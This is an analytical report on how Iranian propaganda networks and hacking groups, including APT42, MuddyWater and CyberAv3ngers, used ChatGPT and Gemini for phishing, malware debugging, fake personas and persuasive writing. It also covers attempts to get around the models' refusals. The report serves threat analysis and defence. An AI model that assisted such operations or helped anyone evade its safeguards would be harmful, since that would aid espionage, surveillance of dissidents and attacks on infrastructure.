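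This is plausible for long articles, because an editor who reads a whole column is more likely to notice odd phrasing. The Scottish network succeeded with short posts, in which weak English is easy to hide. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI also thought AI had given malicious operators greater fluency and editorial ability. But OpenAI concluded overall, in a passage Antoniuk quotes, that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age," and that AI made some of the work easier.

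AI deserves little credit for getting the persona published on Daily Kos, because it was easy to do. The site told NPR that the persona had posted in its community section, where anyone can sign up. Staff do not review posts there before publication, so the persona's posts do not show whether ChatGPT's English could persuade an editor. The section's rules forbid "pretending to be someone you're not," but the posts were still online when NPR published its story.

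Middle East Monitor's conduct better supports Linvill's view. NBC News counted at least 21 articles there by four of the invented journalists, according to NPR. If OpenAI's count includes all of them, they make up about a fifth of its total. The outlet did not respond to NPR's request for comment and has taken down the author pages, so its review process is unknown. But it repeatedly published articles by four invented people, so any identity checks it made were evidently too weak. A video call would probably have exposed Hoskins, and checking his Instagram account might have too, if the location label was visible at the time.

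Linvill is probably right that AI helped, because these outlets seem to have judged contributors mainly by their writing, which ChatGPT can improve. The operation depended at least as much on the outlets not checking anything else. OpenAI is well placed to measure how much AI contributed, since its logs should contain both the operators' drafts and the revised versions. Knowing how many pitches editors rejected would also help measure this.

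Iran Journal reports that OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August 2026, but it also found one of the bylines on an article from October. The operators could have republished the article, taken it from a backlog, or edited it with another model, but the bylines did not disappear immediately after the bans.

### Google's findings and the war's viral videos

In its May 2026 report, Google listed Iran with Russia, China and Saudi Arabia as countries whose operators were using AI to produce political satire and material promoting particular narratives, some of it for print, including posters. Google saw the main advances in software operators built to support their own work and in AI-generated audio about contentious political topics, but it did not break these advances down by country. It had not found the generated content in circulation, and it concluded that none of these attempts had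 given influence operators "breakthrough capabilities."

Bogus Bylines had been placing articles for ten months by then. The two findings are compatible because Google and OpenAI examined users of different models. Google may also have missed text that operators reworded before publishing, while OpenAI had seven bylines to search for.

According to Ynetnews's account of Google's September report, Iranian operators used language models to write detailed prompts for image generators, specifying studio lighting, camera angle and skin texture, to create photorealistic faces for online personas. Unlike the Pinterest photos that some Storm-2035 accounts seem to have used, a generated face can't be traced to an original through a reverse image search.

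The operators also told the models to act as specialists, such as an energy-market analyst or a psychological-warfare expert, and to use persuasion techniques in the text. These requests are more elaborate than the requests for translations and headlines that Google described in January 2025. This is evidence that the operators became more skilled with the tools, but not that their influence grew, because Ynetnews mentions no published results or audience.

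The security company Recorded Future (2026) judged that AI had "almost certainly" increased the speed, scale and effectiveness of Iranian operations between January and June 2026. This does not directly contradict Google, because the judgement covers military and cyber operations as well as propaganda, and because operators can work faster without gaining any new capability. The claim about effectiveness is harder to reconcile with Bogus Bylines, where the mass-produced comments failed and the articles that did better appeared only a few times a month.

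Some Iranian AI propaganda did reach a large audience that year. RRM Canada (2026), a Canadian government unit that monitors foreign information operations, studied AI-made videos with Lego-style figures from an outlet called Explosive Media. The videos criticized Trump's handling of the war and sometimes targeted Israel and Gulf Arab states. RRM Canada estimated that at least 83 million users worldwide saw them in March 2026, the first month of the war, with the most views on TikTok. It linked the operation directly to the Iranian state, a firmer attribution than OpenAI could make for Bogus Bylines.

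The videos also received extensive news coverage. Whatever models their makers used, the videos are a partial exception to Nimmo's argument about distribution, because viewers and journalists will spread propaganda they find entertaining or newsworthy enough.

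## What have Iranian hacking groups used ChatGPT and Gemini for?

Iranian hackers have asked the models for some of the same help as the propagandists, especially with translation and writing fluent English. They have also asked for help with code, background on people they might target, and explanations of known security flaws. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have named at least five groups. The companies usually concluded that the models helped the hackers work faster but didn't give them new abilities, although Google's assessment of hackers in general began to change in late 2025.

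### Crimson Sandstorm, February 2024

Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connected to the IRGC, had been active since at least 2017. It had attacked defense, shipping, transportation, healthcare and technology organizations, often by tricking people into installing malware the group had written. Its members could therefore write code and deceive people before ChatGPT existed.

The group used ChatGPT to generate phishing emails, including one that posed as an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. It also asked for short pieces of code for apps and websites, and for help with errors. It tried to get help hiding malware from security software, but Microsoft did not report whether ChatGPT provided any. The only refusals Microsoft mentioned in that disclosure were of coding requests from a Chinese group.

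OpenAI closed the accounts and said its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious work beyond what people could already do with public tools that don't use AI. It had reached this conclusion in earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside security experts, and would repeat it later in the year. OpenAI judged that the hackers' activity was consistent with those tests, but it did not measure how much time Crimson Sandstorm saved or whether anyone fell for the emails. Microsoft looked for attacks and had found no significant ones that used the models it was monitoring.

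OpenAI judges a model by whether it lets hackers do things they otherwise couldn't, so a model can be rated "limited" and still save a group a lot of work. For example, an operator with poor English who could already have paid someone to write a convincing email posing as a development agency can use ChatGPT to get ten versions in a few minutes.

### CyberAv3ngers and Storm-0817, October 2024

CyberAv3ngers attacks the controllers that run machinery in water systems, factories and power networks. In November 2023 it compromised controllers at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and in December an attack disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. OpenAI cited public reporting for the group's link to the IRGC.

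According to OpenAI, much of the group's activity on ChatGPT was research that an attacker would once have done with a search engine. The users asked about default passwords for industrial equipment, known flaws in various products, and electricity companies and contractors in Jordan. They also asked for help with scripts, disguising code, and collecting passwords after a break-in. OpenAI listed the requests but did not say which ones ChatGPT refused.

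OpenAI concluded that the exchanges gave CyberAv3ngers no new capability, resource or information. This is plausible because much of the material is in manuals and public databases. But the group's campaigns often relied on weak passwords and well-documented flaws, so it didn't need anything new to do damage. It matters more whether ChatGPT helped the group find poorly protected targets sooner. OpenAI published nothing that would answer this, and it did not connect the prompts to any particular attack.

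Defenders learned from the prompts that the group might be interested in Jordan and Central Europe, whereas its known targets were mostly associated with Israel, the United States or Ireland. The group also asked about software that it had not been known to attack.

OpenAI's *STORM-0817* (2024) describes the other group, Storm-0817, as based in Iran and names no state body behind it. The group was building Android surveillance malware that could collect contacts, call logs, screenshots, the phone's location and files received through WhatsApp. The operators asked ChatGPT to help debug the malware and write the server software that would receive the stolen data. OpenAI called the malware "relatively rudimentary" and named no victims.

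The group also wanted a tool to collect details about the followers of Instagram accounts, and seems to have tested it on an Iranian journalist who criticized the government. It used ChatGPT to translate the LinkedIn profiles of people at Pakistan's National Center for Cyber Security into Persian. An intelligence service would want to watch both the journalist and the Pakistani specialists. This is consistent with state work but doesn't prove it, and OpenAI did not draw that conclusion.

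OpenAI again judged the help "limited, incremental." Across all the cases in the October report, it had seen no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs" in hackers' ability to create substantially new malware.

### The heaviest users of Gemini, January 2025

Google's January 2025 report covered far more groups in less detail. Its analysts examined prompts that known government-backed groups had typed into the Gemini web app. A Google spokesperson told the technology news publisher TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. The analysts found groups from more than 20 countries, and the Iranian groups used Gemini most.

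Google counted more than ten Iranian groups using Gemini and attributed over 30% of their use to one of them, APT42. Malpedia, a public catalog of malware and hacking groups, describes APT42 as a state-sponsored espionage group that watches people and organizations of strategic interest to Iran's government. Google also called it government-backed, and Ynetnews reports that analysts believe it is affiliated with the IRGC. Other researchers call it Charming Kitten or Mint Sandstorm, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

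APT42 used Gemini to research defense and policy experts, and to write and translate phishing material, some of it tailored to a US defense organization. It also asked about publicly known flaws in several products. Google described phishing as the group's focus but also wrote that most of its efforts went into researching these flaws, so it is unclear which took more of its time. The group also asked for help with training material on how teams that simulate attacks could use AI, which Google took as a sign that APT42 was studying AI as a hacking tool.

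Iranian groups generally asked for programming help, explanations of error messages, and translations between Persian, Hebrew and English. Some researched individual dissidents. Others asked about drones, satellite jamming, the F-35 fighter and Israel's missile defenses. These questions look more like ordinary military intelligence work than preparation for a hack.

Gemini helped with common tasks such as summarizing, explaining and simple coding, and refused more elaborate or openly malicious requests. Google reported that attempts to bypass Gemini's safety controls had failed. It did not break the refusals down by country, so outsiders cannot tell how often Gemini refused Iranian hackers. Google concluded that government-backed groups were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities."

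"Heaviest users" refers to the volume of use. IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers* reports that Google counted twenty Chinese groups and nine North Korean ones. Iran therefore seems to have led with fewer groups than China, which would mean that the average Iranian group used Gemini more than the average Chinese one. A group could use Gemini heavily because it is busy or because it needs a lot explained.

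The kinds of request a group made indicate its skill better than how much it used Gemini, though still only roughly. Russian groups barely used Gemini during the period, but that is no reason to think they were the weakest hackers. Chinese groups focused on getting deeper into a network, taking data out and avoiding detection, which matter most to someone who has already broken in. Iranian groups also asked about exploiting flaws, but much of what Google listed for them was background research and routine help with code.

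### MuddyWater and APT42, November 2025

Google's November 2025 report added a second major Iranian group, MuddyWater, which Google then called TEMP.Zagros and described as state-sponsored. *Beyond Hacktivism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places the group in Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The ministry is part of the civilian government under the president, while the IRGC answers to the supreme leader. If both attributions are right, hackers from two rival branches of the Iranian state were using Gemini.

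Google found that MuddyWater members used Gemini for research to support the group's switch from publicly available hacking tools to its own malware. Google called this switch an evolution in the group's capability. When Gemini refused some of their requests, the members tried to get around the refusals, but Google did not report how often this worked.

One of the group's operators exposed it by asking for help with a script that received encrypted commands. The script contained the encryption key and the address of the server that controlled the malware. Google used what it learned to disrupt the wider campaign. Storm-0817 had revealed its test domain to OpenAI in much the same way. Getting a chatbot's help with malware means sharing the code with the company that runs it, so careful groups have a good reason to run a model on their own computers.

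MuddyWater is probably the best example of an Iranian group that may have gained an ability with a model's help. Developing custom malware was fairly new for the group. Google did not estimate how much Gemini contributed to this change, and MuddyWater might have managed without it once it had decided to write its own malware.

APT42 was still mainly using Gemini for phishing. Its messages often impersonated people from well-known think tanks and used invitations to events or discussions of geopolitics as bait. The group also tried to build what Google's report calls a "Data Processing Agent." This tool was meant to turn a question in ordinary language into a database query, so that a user could find the owner of a phone number, follow a person's travel or list people who had something in common.

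The tool was an "agent" only in a loose sense, since it looked things up for a person and did not carry out attacks. Google put this work under productivity too, and a competent programmer could have built such a tool without Gemini. But a working version could seriously affect the people in the database, because it would let an intelligence officer who can't program search their data directly. APT42 gave Gemini the layout of several kinds of sensitive personal data, which suggests that the group already had such data or expected to get it. Google disabled the accounts and did not report that the group ever finished the tool.

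### APT42 in 2026

By February 2026, Google had also reported that APT42 used Gemini to look for official email addresses and research a target's possible business partners, which helped the group find a believable reason to get in touch. The group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a reply. Doing this by hand takes hours for each target and requires knowing the target's language and profession well.

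According to the same report, APT42 was developing new malware and other attack tools, and used Gemini to write and debug code and to research ways to exploit flaws. This went further than the phishing and general research of a year earlier. Google wrote that the coding activity by APT42 and several Chinese groups had triggered Gemini's safety responses, but it did not specify which of APT42's requests Gemini refused. It also did not name any finished APT42 malware containing Gemini's code.

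Google connected some other groups' prompts to real attacks. One unattributed group used Gemini to look up email accounts, and Google soon saw phishing messages go to all of them. Google published no such match for APT42, so outsiders know what the group prepared but not whether the preparation led to successful attacks.

Google's May 2026 report named no Iranian hacking group. This is weak evidence that Iranian groups had stopped using Gemini, because Google publishes only selected cases. Anthropic found misuse originating in Iran among the cases it disrupted between January and July, according to Digital Journal's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026).

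APT42 reappeared in Google's September report under a new name, CALANQUE ION. Google had begun renaming hacking groups in July, as its *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) explains, and "Ion" marks the Iranian ones, according to SecurityWeek. Ynetnews reports that the group was now using models, including Gemini, to help develop infrastructure for attacks. It was also experimenting with taking apart software licensing systems, hoping to get around corporate defenses. Google reported that the activity triggered its protections and that it blocked the accounts involved. Ynetnews mentions no successful attack from either project.

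### From productivity gains to "essential tools"

In November 2025, Google announced that hackers were no longer using AI only for productivity, because some had deployed malware that uses a language model while it runs. Sandra Joyce, the vice president of Google Threat Intelligence, was more cautious, saying that hackers were "experimenting" with such malware in active operations. Google listed five examples and linked none of them to Iran.

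| Google report | General verdict | Most advanced Iranian use reported | Most advanced use reported only for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Productivity gains, no novel capabilities | Research on exploiting known flaws, help with code | Chinese groups sought deeper access to networks |
| November 2025 | No longer only productivity gains | MuddyWater's research for custom malware | A Russian group's malware got commands from a model during real attacks |
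| February 2026 | "Essential tools," but no breakthrough capabilities | APT42's development of malware and attack tools | Chinese groups showed interest in AI agents |
| May 2026 | Moving toward use on an industrial scale | No hacking group named | Suspected Chinese hackers used agents against a Japanese technology firm |
| September 2026 | Shift from assistants to autonomous agents | APT42's attack infrastructure and licensing experiments | A criminal's agent ran a large scanning operation |

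The phrase "essential tools" is compatible with the January 2025 verdict, though it sounds like a reversal, because a tool can be essential even if it only speeds up work people could already do. Google applied the phrase to government-backed hackers in general, and to three tasks: technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages quickly. It fits APT42 well, since the group was doing all three. But one group is weak evidence about the other Iranian groups Google had counted a year earlier, most of which it never named.

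The evidence is much weaker for Iranian use of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. In the May case, suspected Chinese hackers used agents that could choose their next tool and check for flaws by themselves. In September's main example, a financially motivated attacker planned, built and launched a campaign to steal passwords and other credentials in under six hours, while an agent managed the scanning and fixed problems as they came up. Ynetnews describes this case in an article whose headline is about Iran's expanding use of AI, so readers could easily attribute it to Iran by mistake.

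Google's November 2026 report opens by describing hackers' growing use of frameworks in which several agents work together. It is describing hackers in general, so this isn't evidence that Iranian groups have adopted such frameworks, though they may well try. Recorded Future predicted in July that Iran would probably keep using AI to develop and deploy digital threats faster, and criminals have already shown that running an agent doesn't take a state's resources. APT42's phishing would be an obvious place to start, because an agent could find an address, invent a persona and write the message in sequence. In February, Google described hackers using models to hold whole conversations with victims and win their trust, but it reported APT42 using them only to prepare its approach.
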